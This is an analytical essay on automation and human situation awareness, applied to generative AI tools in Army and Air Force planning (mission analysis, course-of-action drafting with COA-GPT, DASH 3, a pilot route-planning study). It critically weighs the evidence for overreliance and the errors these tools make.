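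Harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and her colleagues attributed this to the generation effect, arguing that people who choose an action themselves stay more aware of the situation. But the generation effect has held up poorly outside experiments with word lists. The −0.90 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed when they returned to manual work, and both came from the same research group.

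One of the six used a military task. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 participants match targets to the units that could fire on them in a simulated command-and-control system. One form of support organised the information, and three others recommended what to do. All four sped up decisions when the support was correct. When the more reliable version made a mistake, accuracy fell more among people given recommendations than among people given only organised information. With the less reliable version, both kinds of support did harm. So limiting the machine to organising information protects people only if most of the information is correct.

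Rovira and her colleagues measured whether participants picked the right unit, not whether they could have explained the battle. But their result suggests a mechanism that would matter in a command post. Someone who receives organised data still has to compare the options, and may discover the mistake while doing so, whereas someone who receives a recommendation can skip the comparison.

### Where planning crosses the boundary

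The steps of the MDMP fit the four stages only roughly, since the scheme describes people controlling machines and not people writing plans.

| Planning step | What a tool might do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Collect orders, maps and running estimates | Gathering information |
| Mission analysis | List tasks and limits, assess the enemy | Gathering and analysing information |
| Course of action development | Draft candidate plans | Selecting an action |
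| Wargaming | Predict how a plan fares against enemy responses | Analysing information about a possible action |
| Comparison and approval | Score the options and recommend one | Selecting an action |
| Orders production | Write and distribute the order | Carrying out the action |

If the laboratory pattern holds for planning, the risk to understanding should rise at course of action development. Until then, the tool gives the staff information about the situation, and people still have to decide what to do. From then on, the staff reacts to the tool's proposal. The risk should be greater still if the tool recommends a single plan instead of offering several.

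The last row is an exception to the rule that later stages carry more risk. In most of the research, a machine that carries out an action has also taken over some of the earlier work. A staff that debates the options, decides, and uses a tool only to write up the decision still does the earlier stages itself. The tool also only writes the order, while the battalions still fight the battle.

Language models make the boundary harder to see. A cockpit display automates the stage its designer chose, but a language model can move through three stages in one sentence. Suppose an officer at the river asks for a summary of the evening's reports. The tool writes that bridging trucks have gathered at the northern site, that the main crossing will probably come there, and that the reserve should be ready to move. The officer asked for information but also received an assessment and the start of a recommendation.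 Even a summary that mentions only the trucks contains an assessment, because the tool treated whatever it left out as less important.

The three statements also differ in how easily the staff can check them. A second drone can confirm the trucks, and by morning the staff will know where the enemy crossed, but they may never learn whether keeping the reserve at the crossroads would have been better. A staff that wants to stay on the safer side of the boundary therefore has to look at what the tool has written rather than rely on the name of the planning step.

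A proper test of the prediction with generative AI would vary the stage at which the model helps, make the model fail, and then measure what people understand. Few experiments do all of this. Discussion is ahead of the experiments, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the older worry to AI agents. In one experiment, *Thinking Twice* (2026), people solved brain teasers with generative AI. Some had its help from the start, and others had to attempt an answer first. Those who tried first did better and engaged more with their prompts.

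That result gives some support to the doctrine that commanders should do their own analysis before the staff briefs them. But the AI in the experiment always gave helpful answers, so the experiment could not show whether trying a problem first protects people from a tool that is wrong. The experiment also used brain teasers, which, unlike a military situation, do not change while someone is solving them.

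### Evidence against the prediction

Endsley herself produced one of the results hardest to reconcile with the idea that selecting actions is the dangerous thing to automate. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) splits the third stage into generating options and choosing among them. This suits planning well because staffs also develop courses of action in one step and choose among them in another.

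*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), an earlier account, describes the set-up. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen, and earned rewards for eliminating them before they reached it. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. They worked at ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In some trials, the automation failed three times for a minute each. In others, the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked the students what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

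The students understood the situation better when the computer made the choice or shared in it than when they chose alone. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to students having less time to look at the boxes when they also had to choose. Overload can damage understanding as much as passivity can. A staff with two hours to plan and six sections reporting at once might likewise understand more if a tool took over some of the scoring.

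However, the students had only seconds for each choice, while a commander may have an hour to compare three courses of action. The students better understood which boxes mattered most and how far they had got with each, but a commander has to understand why one plan would fail if a road flooded, which a person can't learn by looking at the screen for longer.

The students performed worse when they generated options jointly with the computer than when either the person or the machine did so alone. They handled fewer boxes, although some of the joint arrangements also let the fewest slip through. Bainbridge had described a similar case, in which a computer aid made results worse because the operator made every decision anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. Staffs that draft a plan together with the tool as a compromise may likewise do the work twice and have less time to think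 about the enemy. If they have hours available, the extra comparison could also be useful, and an experiment with a box-moving task cannot show which will happen.

The experiment did support one of the older fears. Students recovered more slowly from a failure when they had been lining up targets in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought the students had stopped watching the present task while they concentrated on future ones, which also take up most of a planner's time.

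### The control-room dispute

A broader objection is that most of these experiments tested students on simple tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reviewed the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis and found only four with participants who were not students. Most of the correlations in those four were zero. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple systems cannot predict performance in complex ones.

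*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out test procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator. A computer system guided them through the steps, in one manual version and three with increasing automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. With more automation, crews handled failures no worse, and their workload did not change.

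Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The computer system that helped the crews never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant.
- The awareness measure asked which readings were important, and did not ask what those readings currently were.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop as automation increased.
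- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect.
- It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether routine gains came at the cost of worse performance after failures.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and still concluded that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. Wickens and his colleagues accepted that the question remains open for such work.

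The objections carry different weight for a commander. The point about the valve is a good one if the concern is that the planning tool will go down or give bad advice. But commanders also worry that the enemy will do something unexpected, such as crossing in the south, while the tool still works. That situation is more like a stuck valve than a crashed computer, and the nuclear experiment is mildly reassuring about it.

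The study's awareness measure is also more relevant to command than the critics allow, because knowing which facts matter is a large part of a mental model, and commanders can ask someone else for the current fuel figure. However, a licensed operator may know from years of training which readings matter, whatever the computer does during the test, while a brigade commander facing an unfamiliar enemy has no such knowledge to rely on.

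Skraaning and Jamieson have since argued for a wider definition of automation failure. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* explains that they include cases where the automation works as designed but receives false data from another part of the system. For example, a planning tool might route the reserve along a flooded road because nobody has entered the flood. Experiments in which the screen goes dead provide little evidence of how quickly people would notice this kind of failure.

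Automation can also impair experts. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave airline pilots a decision aid for in-flight icing. Accurate information helped them, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than they did with no aid, especially when the display told them what to do instead of describing the problem. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a milder harm among 12 professional pilots in a targeting task. They responded more slowly to a monitoring task when the computer did everything than when it found and identified the target but left weapon release to them. Both results are consistent with leaving the choice of action to people, though neither experiment asked pilots to explain a situation or rebuild a plan.

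The evidence makes it sensible to be careful with generative AI tools from course of action development onward, but it is too thin to justify banning them. An experienced staff might find that the expected harm never appears.

### A lone operator and a command post

In the typical experiment, a person does a task, a machine takes it over, and the person then has to take it back. Commanders are rarely in that position, because their staffs already draft the options for them. When a tool takes over the drafting, staff officers, more than commanders, go from an active role to a passive one, as the participants did.

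Few of these experiments asked people to make a plan, though Layton, Smith and McCoy's 1994 study of rerouting flights did. In most of them, the automation failed suddenly and obviously, and participants had seconds to respond. A commander whose tool fails may have ten minutes or three hours, with officers nearby who know the terrain. That should make recovery easier than it was for the participants.

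Noticing the failure may be much harder. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, and she wanted such systems to fail obviously. But a plan based on a wrong assumption reads as well as a sound one, and the battalions may be moving before anyone discovers, for example, that the reserve's road is flooded.

A command post also has several people who can catch a mistake. Cooke argues that researchers should study how the whole group of people and machines responds to a failure, instead of how a single operator does. She describes an experiment in which teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated drone. One member, secretly working for the researchers, played an autonomous AI teammate and made deliberate errors, such as misunderstanding messages. In other trials, part of the display failed.

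The two human teammates coped well with the broken display by passing each other the missing information, but they struggled with the AI teammate. They could get it to comply only by repeating the request, and many teams gave up and moved on without the photograph. Some participants thought they must be at fault, because they were new to the task and the AI ought to know it better. A young battalion planner, working alone and short of time, could easily think the same when using a tool trained on every manual.

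## Analysing the mission with AI

Mission analysis looks like a good place for a staff to start using generative AI, because much of the work is reading. The tool mostly gathers and analyses information, which did people less harm in automation experiments than letting a machine choose what to do. But every later step builds on this one, so if the staff misunderstands the problem here, the whole plan may be wrong.

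Staffs also tend to rush mission analysis. Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who observed and coached units at the Hohenfels training area in Germany, complains that staffs jump straight to the courses of action. *Planning* cites an Army recommendation to spend 30 percent of planning time on mission analysis and 20 percent on developing courses of action. A brigade with 16 hours to plan would then spend a little under five hours on mission analysis.

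### Fourteen students and two students

The US Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, compared manual and automated mission analysis. Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student, describe the trial in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two others built AI agents on Vantage, a Palantir data platform, and had the agents do the analysis.

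The pair ended up with four agents. One read the order, the doctrine and the commander's guidance, and produced running estimates, tasks, constraints, facts and assumptions. An intelligence agent described the terrain and the enemy. A third combined their results into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action. The last turned everything into a briefing.

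The fourteen students took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours. The pair using AI agents took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent one of those two hours setting up the agents. The AI brief scored 60 percent equivalence to the human one, or 90 percent excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw.

These percentages measured how closely the AI's products resembled the human ones, not their quality. A score of 100 would have meant an exact match, so an agent could have lost marks for noticing something the fourteen students had missed. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'. They don't explain who did the scoring, or whether the scorers knew which brief came from the AI.

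Nobody tested how well either team understood the mission. The pair may have understood it less well than the fourteen students who had worked through it, or better, if each of those students knew only one part. An examiner could have found out by questioning both teams for twenty minutes.

The two hours Weist and Kepley report also leave out checking, since they cover only setting up the agents and generating the products. Weist and Kepley call human validation essential and argue that it protects staffs against trusting the tool too much and losing their skills, but the trial did not test whether it does.

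### Reading the order

The staff reads the higher headquarters' order to learn what the higher commander intends, what resources the unit will have and what neighbouring units will do. A language model can summarise a long order in seconds and answer questions about any annex. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (From the Green Notebook, 2025) suggests having a model draft a problem statement and outline the mission analysis briefing before the first planning session.

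There is a good case for giving some of this work to AI. Pitts writes that immature staffs spend most of mission analysis recording what the commander already knows from the order. Software can copy unit boundaries onto a slide, for example, without much harm to anyone's understanding.

But someone who reads only a summary can't see what it leaves out. Suppose an engineer annex requires the brigade at the river to keep the southern approach road usable, because the division wants to counterattack along it in two days. The summary correctly lists the brigade's tasks as holding the river line and stopping the enemy at both crossing sites, but omits the instruction about the road. The staff then plans to blow craters in the road. An officer who had read the annex might also have forgotten the instruction, but might have remembered it when somebody proposed the craters.

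### Tasks and limits

Next the staff lists the specified and implied tasks and picks out the essential ones, which the unit must carry out to accomplish the mission. Weist and Kepley judged the agents' task lists robust, which is plausible because the specified tasks are written in the text.

Constraints are harder to extract. These are restrictions from the higher headquarters that require or forbid an action. The Center for Army Lessons Learned points out that some may be in annexes or on a map overlay, such as the edge of a no-fire area, and that commanders may give others orally. A tool that has only the text of the order will miss any constraints the division commander gave orally at the briefing.

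Listing a task is also different from analysing it. In an example from Pitts, a unit has orders to cross a river. An immature staff writes "conduct river crossing" on its list and moves on. A mature staff works out where the river is narrow enough for a bridge, where the banks and approaches would support one, and where nobody could cross. It also asks whether the crossing comes early or late in the advance. The answers rule out some plans before the staff starts developing them.

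A language model can also generate these questions, and can answer them if it has good data on the banks and roads. But if the model does this work, the staff gets a list of workable sites without having thought about the rejected ones. That may not matter until the enemy shells the chosen site. Then officers who ruled out the other sites themselves will know which were impossible and which were only slower.

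### Terrain and enemy

The Center for Army Lessons Learned calls the study of terrain and enemy arguably the most important part of the planning process. The college's agents did worst at it, scoring 30 percent on that part of the brief. They described obstacles and likely enemy positions accurately but could not plot them on a map. The agents ran on models roughly equal to GPT-4.1, which is now well out of date, so newer tools may be able to draw the maps too.

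Somebody still has to look at the map. Pitts recalls an operations officer who showed him on a map where his tank company should fire from to support an attack. Pitts pointed out a large hill between that position and the objective. If the recommendation had come as a well-written paragraph, both of them might have missed the hill.

The intelligence section also has to make sense of far more reports than it can read. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested how much AI helps. They gave 29 soldiers on a German master's course in intelligence 50 news articles, many of them irrelevant, about a poison gas attack in Syria in 2017. Fourteen could put questions to a language model, read its summaries, and see names and places highlighted. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer questions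 in their own words and five more to judge how likely various claims were. Seven experienced analysts, working without AI or a time limit, provided the benchmark answers and took almost four hours on average.

The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. They gained most on short factual questions. On questions that required a longer argument from ambiguous evidence, Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference, although a group of 29 may be too small to detect one. The soldiers with AI were no more confident in their judgements than the others, which is mildly reassuring, since a tool that raised confidence more than accuracy would be dangerous.

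This experiment comes closer to measuring understanding than the college's trial did, because the soldiers had to write their own answers and make their own estimates. But they had the tool in front of them the whole time, and nobody gave them a new report to see whether they would change their minds.

The AI search got two trick questions wrong. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, but none had. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and there weren't any. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that could answer the question.

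A commander at the river could run into the same problem. The best clue that the bridging trucks in the north are a decoy is that no artillery has moved up behind them. If an intelligence officer asks the tool which guns are supporting the northern crossing, it may offer guns reported nearby. Newer models may be better at answering "none", but the officer can also ask a better question, such as whether there is any evidence of artillery support.

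People who know the reports can use the tool's mistakes to sharpen their own view. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student group at the college that had no intelligence officer and used Anthropic's model Claude instead. During the exercise, the students received 40 reports and had to decide which of five plans the enemy was following. Claude estimated a 60 to 65 percent chance of an envelopment in the east. The students gave more weight than Claude did to heavy bridging equipment on another route. They left Claude's assessment unchanged and used it as a contrary opinion while more reports came in.

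Noll and McConnell believe that these arguments gave the students a deeper understanding of the situation, but they measured nothing, had no comparison group, and don't say who turned out to be right about the bridges. Still, the students could argue about the bridges only because they knew about them and had an opinion on their significance. A group that had read only Claude's final percentages would have had much less basis for an argument.

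### Facts and assumptions

Army doctrine treats a fact as a statement that is true, or that people consider true at the time. An assumption is something the staff accepts without proof because it can't continue planning otherwise. It should be likely and necessary. The staff should try to replace each assumption with a fact, and prepare an alternative in case an important assumption proves false. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be wrong.

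A language model can quickly produce a long list of assumptions, but a plan that depends on many assumptions is more likely to fail. The more serious danger is that an assumption is listed as a fact. "The reserve can reach either crossing site in ninety minutes" looks like a fact, but it is true only if the roads are dry, refugees aren't using them and the battalion gets the order promptly. Whoever worked out the ninety minutes knows this, but a reader may not.

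Weist and Kepley report that their agents revealed hidden assumptions, but they give no examples. Wilcox and Metcalf saw an AI tool fail to do this in an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which students who were Army strategists proposed American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and the tool never mentioned it. Taiwan was also missing from the scenario and the students' papers. The human lead facilitator noticed the omission.

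Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, reason about anything unprecedented. One exercise with an old model is too little evidence for so broad a claim, especially as the students had also missed Taiwan. A simpler explanation is that the tool relied on the account of the situation that people gave it. If so, a staff that asks a tool to check its assumptions should also ask what the documents leave out, and should not treat a short answer as proof that nothing is missing.

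### Stating the problem

All this work should lead to a statement of the problem. Pitts wants the staff to name the hardest thing the unit has to do and the conditions that make it hard. He thinks a statement such as "how do we conduct the breach?" is worthless.

In one of his examples, a unit must get through an obstacle belt that enemy anti-tank weapons protect. If the unit has an engineer company, the hard part is dealing with the weapons, because the breach is easy after that. If it loses the engineers, the enemy and the ground stay the same, but the hard part is now the obstacle itself, and the commander may need a plan that avoids it.

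At the river, the staff could ask how to defend the river line. It would be more useful to ask how to avoid committing the only reserve, which needs ninety minutes to reach either of the two crossing sites, before they know which crossing is real. A language model could write either question, probably in better prose than a tired captain. But a staff that receives the question ready-made may never consider whether another problem, such as moving civilians out of the way, is harder. If the model drafts the problem statement before the first meeting, as From the Green Notebook suggests doing, the staff may also anchor on that draft.

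The college's AI brief had a problem statement and criteria for comparing courses of action but no risk assessments, an omission Weist and Kepley blame on gaps in the agents' instructions. The U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk* argues that the problem statement, the initial risk estimate and the criteria are almost the same thing in different formats. An officer who had worked out why the mission was hard would probably have noticed that the risks were missing.

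### From three pages to twenty

AI can also increase the amount a staff has to read. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Weist, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students acted as a division staff. A single medical service officer, with little experience of targeting or intelligence collection, used AI to play the corps headquarters above them. The intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but with AI they averaged 20 and included an updated commander's intent, changes to air support and complications involving civilians.

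Weist presents this as greater depth, and it may well have enriched the exercise, but he did not measure whether the students understood more. He also warns that relying too much on AI could produce "voluminous but shallow products". At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, three pages take 6 minutes to read and 20 pages take 40. A busy officer will skim the 20 pages or have another model summarise them.

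The faculty fed the system's summaries back into it, and by the third day it was predicting the enemy's movements five days ahead. But the system was also generating the reports about the enemy, so it was partly predicting its own output. In a real headquarters, feeding summaries back in could make a guess in Monday's summary a source for Wednesday's.

More text helps when it answers a question the reader has, but the soldiers in the German experiment gave their highest rating to the feature that shortened the articles by about half or more.

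Length does harm in running estimates, and a language model can help. Villanueva and colleagues partly blame poor estimates on templates that put facts and assumptions first and conclusions last. They also criticise staffs that update their estimates only once or twice a day, in time for meetings. A model can put the conclusions first and revise them whenever a report arrives, which is one reason Richards and Arrington would begin with estimates.

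Suppose the tool calculates at midnight that the brigade has enough artillery ammunition for 30 hours. If the enemy crosses at both sites and the guns have to fire twice as fast, the ammunition will last only 15 hours. A logistics officer who did the calculation will think of this as soon as the second crossing begins, but one who only approved the estimate may still be telling the commander that there are 30 hours left.

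### How errors get through

In the college's trial, the agent that wrote the briefing had no access to the original scenario documents. It worked only from the other agents' output, so it could not have restored any instruction they left out. Human staffs also brief from summaries of summaries, but the briefer has often read at least part of the order.

Fluent writing then makes the gaps harder to notice, a risk that Weist and Kepley acknowledge. A captain's untidy slide with a question mark next to the crossing time at least shows the commander where the staff is unsure.

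An AI can introduce errors when it rewrites a text. Nitzl and colleagues report that when the AI in their system reworded articles, it tended to add outside knowledge from its training. They preferred summaries made mostly by cutting parts of sentences. Staff officers may prefer reworded summaries because they read more smoothly, but these need more checking.

Checking every sentence would mean rereading the whole order, which would use up much of the time saved. A staff can instead have the tool give a paragraph number for each fact, and have an officer look up the facts the plan depends on, such as deadlines, boundaries and limits on fire. This will catch many false statements and unsourced assumptions. It won't catch omissions, because the officer checks only facts that the tool included.

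### Rules for this step

Neither the college nor Nitzl and colleagues tested the rules below, so the case for them is based on how these errors arise. Following all the rules might take two hours, so a staff whose tool saved three hours would still finish sooner than one working by hand.

The commander and the key planners should read the order before any summary of it, because they can notice an omission only if they know what the order says. If the order is very long, each planner can read the main body and the annex for their own field, and use the AI tool to search the rest. Wilcox and Metcalf, who watched a team stick with a flawed first answer, likewise advise people to think about a problem before putting it to an AI tool.

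The staff should write its assumptions by hand before comparing them with the AI tool's list. People who see the tool's list first are likely to correct it instead of making their own. The staff should then discuss any differences. If only the tool listed an assumption, the staff may have been making it without noticing. Assumptions that only the staff listed may come from something outside the documents, such as a remark by the division commander. For each assumption it keeps, the staff should decide what would show it to be false and who will watch for that. Both lists can still miss the same assumption, so it helps to ask an officer from outside the planning team to read them.

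Each section chief should explain the section's estimate to the commander without the screen. Five minutes is enough. The chief gives the conclusion, the two or three facts behind it and what would change it, and the commander asks how the chief got there. Villanueva and colleagues already recommend this test of showing one's work. The chief can look up exact numbers, such as the stock of shells, afterwards. But a logistics officer who can't say what rate of fire the 30 hours assumes should go back to the figures before the staff builds a plan on them.

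## Developing courses of action with AI

Once a staff has stated its problem, it has to develop possible solutions. At this step, a generative AI tool goes from describing the situation to proposing what to do about it, which is where harm appeared most often in the pooled automation experiments. Using a tool here is also tempting because it could save time. A brigade that has 16 hours to plan and follows the Army's recommended split will spend a little over three hours developing courses of action, while a tool can produce several in under a minute.

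### How a tool produces a course of action

COA-GPT is a useful example because its developers, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), published the instructions they gave it. They built it at the Army Research Laboratory around GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old.

The prompt has a standing part and a part that changes with the mission. The standing part is a few sentences that give the model its role, assisting a commander, and name the forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks. The planner then adds the mission, the terrain and the forces. In the laboratory's test, the mission was to cross a river from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. A short paragraph on the terrain gave the direction of the river and the names and coordinates of four bridges. A list of the forces gave each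 unit's number, type, side and position.

The model returns a plan in a fixed format that other software can read. Each plan has a name, a short overview and one command for every friendly unit. The command is either to move to a point and fight whatever the unit meets on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The overview has to explain why the plan is feasible with the time and resources available, why the expected losses are acceptable, why the plan would accomplish the mission and how it differs from the other plans. Human staffs apply much the same tests. But the overview comes before the commands, so the model writes that the plan is feasible before it has given any unit a task. A commander should read that claim as a statement of what the plan is meant to do, since nobody has checked it yet.

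The software then draws the plan as arrows on a map, and the commander can type in changes. After the commander approves a version, the system fights it out in a modified copy of the strategy game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. Let *A* be the number of friendly units that advance over a bridge, *K* the number of enemy units destroyed, *B* the number of friendly units that retreat back over a bridge and *L* the number of friendly units lost. The score is

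*R* = 10(*A* + *K* − *B* − *L*)

Suppose two plans each get all 16 units across. One destroys 12 enemy units and loses 10 of its own, and the other destroys two and loses none. Both score 180, but few commanders would think them equally good.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems that researchers had trained for this scenario, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles. The best version with feedback scored 3.4 percent below a human expert and lost more units. The expert could redirect units throughout the fight, while COA-GPT's units followed their opening commands to the end, so the comparison is weak evidence of who had the better plan. The enemy was easy to plan against because it moved to fixed positions at the crossings, its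 aircraft flew a fixed patrol, and it never tried a feint.

The researchers also scripted the feedback, always giving the same two instructions so that every plan was treated alike. One was for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The other was to send only the scout unit to one bridge, split the remaining ground force into two groups and direct them at the enemy's two artillery units. These instructions already contained most of a course of action, so a person supplied the idea and the model turned it into commands for 16 units. This is close to the division of labour that Schmitt and Klein recommended between commander and staff. The experiment does not show whether a commander who saw the machine's plan first would have thought of attacking the artillery.

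In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reports that the exercise involved thousands of troops and more than 90 technologies. Leaders can now sketch on a shared map to show COA-GPT what they want, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The Army article came out during the exercise and gives no results, but it promises that COA-GPT will cut planning from days or hours to seconds. It leaves for future work how generative AI changes the staff's responsibilities and which mental skills planners will need.

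### The Air Force's 97 percent

The strongest published figures for machine drafting come from the Air Force. In September 2025 it held DASH 3, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Six companies and one Air Force team brought AI tools. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results that Richards and Arrington cite. The best tool produced options in under a minute and 97 percent of them were viable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48 percent for people.

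These figures compare the best AI tool with typical people. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, also told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*) that the company behind that tool had normalised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative text. The human participants got the same briefing package of about 20 pages and had to remember it under pressure. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

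A course of action in this trial was also much smaller than the plan a brigade staff spends three hours on. In the Air Force's scheme, generating one is just one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. People entered the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 was a short sprint, and Ohlund said afterwards that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

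It is unclear whether the tools were language models. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that language models may make things up but that his team saw no such errors. Neither account, however, identifies any of the tools as a language model. Ohlund says the tools took account of fuel, timing and routes, which conventional planning software can also do. This trial therefore gives a staff no good reason to expect 97 percent from a general-purpose chatbot.

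The Air Force's DASH 3 experiment gives a good reason to use AI at this step. People working fast outside their own field produced more bad options than good ones, and a commander gains little from thoroughly understanding a plan that cannot work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said the AI "gave us a solid starting point to build from". But people who build from a machine's plan may think about the problem differently from people who start without one, and the Air Force did not test for that.

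### Thirty pilots and a storm

An experiment with airline pilots did. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 pilots four problems in which bad weather lay across their route. The pilots had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. They all had the same maps, forecasts and fuel estimates, but each group of ten used a different version of a planning aid:

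- *Sketching*: the pilot drew a new route one leg at a time, and the computer worked out the time and fuel.
- *On request*: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for a route within them.
- *Automatic*: the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start, without waiting for a request.

On a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. In each group with computer suggestions, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the pilots who sketched their own routes did so, and six stayed farther away. All these routes were reasonable, but the pilots reasoned differently. To draw the next leg, those who sketched had to zoom in on the point where the routes divided. There they saw how close one route came to the storm and began to wonder whether the forecast was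 right. The other pilots mostly looked at the finished route on the national map and saw that it cleared the weather.

On the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, storms covered a wide area. The computer treated the forecast as certain and suggested a risky eastern route between two severe storms, which could easily have grown together. One of the ten sketchers chose that route, as did three of the ten pilots who could request a suggestion and four of the ten who saw it automatically.

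Those groups are too small for this difference alone to be conclusive. Five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups chose the eastern route. If the version of the aid had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to one would still occur by chance about 30 percent of the time. The result is worth taking seriously mainly because the Portland flight showed a much clearer difference, and because the researchers had asked the pilots to think aloud and could follow how they went wrong.

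The pilots who accepted the poor route had not simply obeyed the computer. The table shows how many pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one direction, such as both north and south of a storm.

| Flight | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
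| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On the trap flight, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions examined an alternative. Several drew the better western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's eastern route. They judged the alternative strictly but never asked what would happen to the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. A staff could do the same at the river. It might reject holding the reserve at the crossroads because the battalion would arrive late in the north, and so accept the tool's plan to send it north at once, without asking whether the bridging trucks are a decoy.

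Most of these pilots could tell a good route from a bad one when asked. In the debriefing, the researchers had each pilot evaluate the full range of routes. Smith and McCoy (1991) write in their interim report, *Enroute Flight Planning*, that the four pilots in the automatic group who had chosen the eastern route then called it a very poor choice. These pilots knew enough to reject the route but had not applied that knowledge while planning.

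The evidence is unclear on whether letting people ask for a suggestion is safer than showing them one automatically. In the interim report, none of the nine pilots in the request group chose the bad route, but in the final paper three of ten did. One more pilot cannot explain the difference, so the researchers must have counted differently. The computer's suggestion also depended on the request. It gave pilots the dangerous eastern route if they ruled out all turbulence and rain, but the better western one if they allowed a little of each. An officer who asks a planning tool for the option with the fewest casualties in the first six hours might likewise get a plan that loses the battle on the second day.

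### When unaided pilots did worse

Pilots who got more help from the computer did better on the flight from Oakland to Joliet. They could pass north of the storm with tailwinds or south of it against strong headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers never looked at the winds. Nine of the ten pilots in the request group and all ten in the automatic group went north.

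Some pilots who sketched their own routes also chose poorly on the trap flight. One arrived at the poor eastern route by choosing each leg separately and never comparing whole routes. Another flew around the entire storm to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues concluded that keeping a person involved does not guarantee more exploration or an acceptable plan. They thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation because it left out what the pilots had failed to consider. They suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that people would have to look at the weather to choose between them, but warned that people might fixate on those two routes and miss a better one.

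The pilots planned alone, each problem lasted minutes, and the storm never moved after they had chosen. The experiment therefore shows what people thought about while planning, but not whether they could have repaired the plan later. This is still a closer measure of understanding than a count of viable options.

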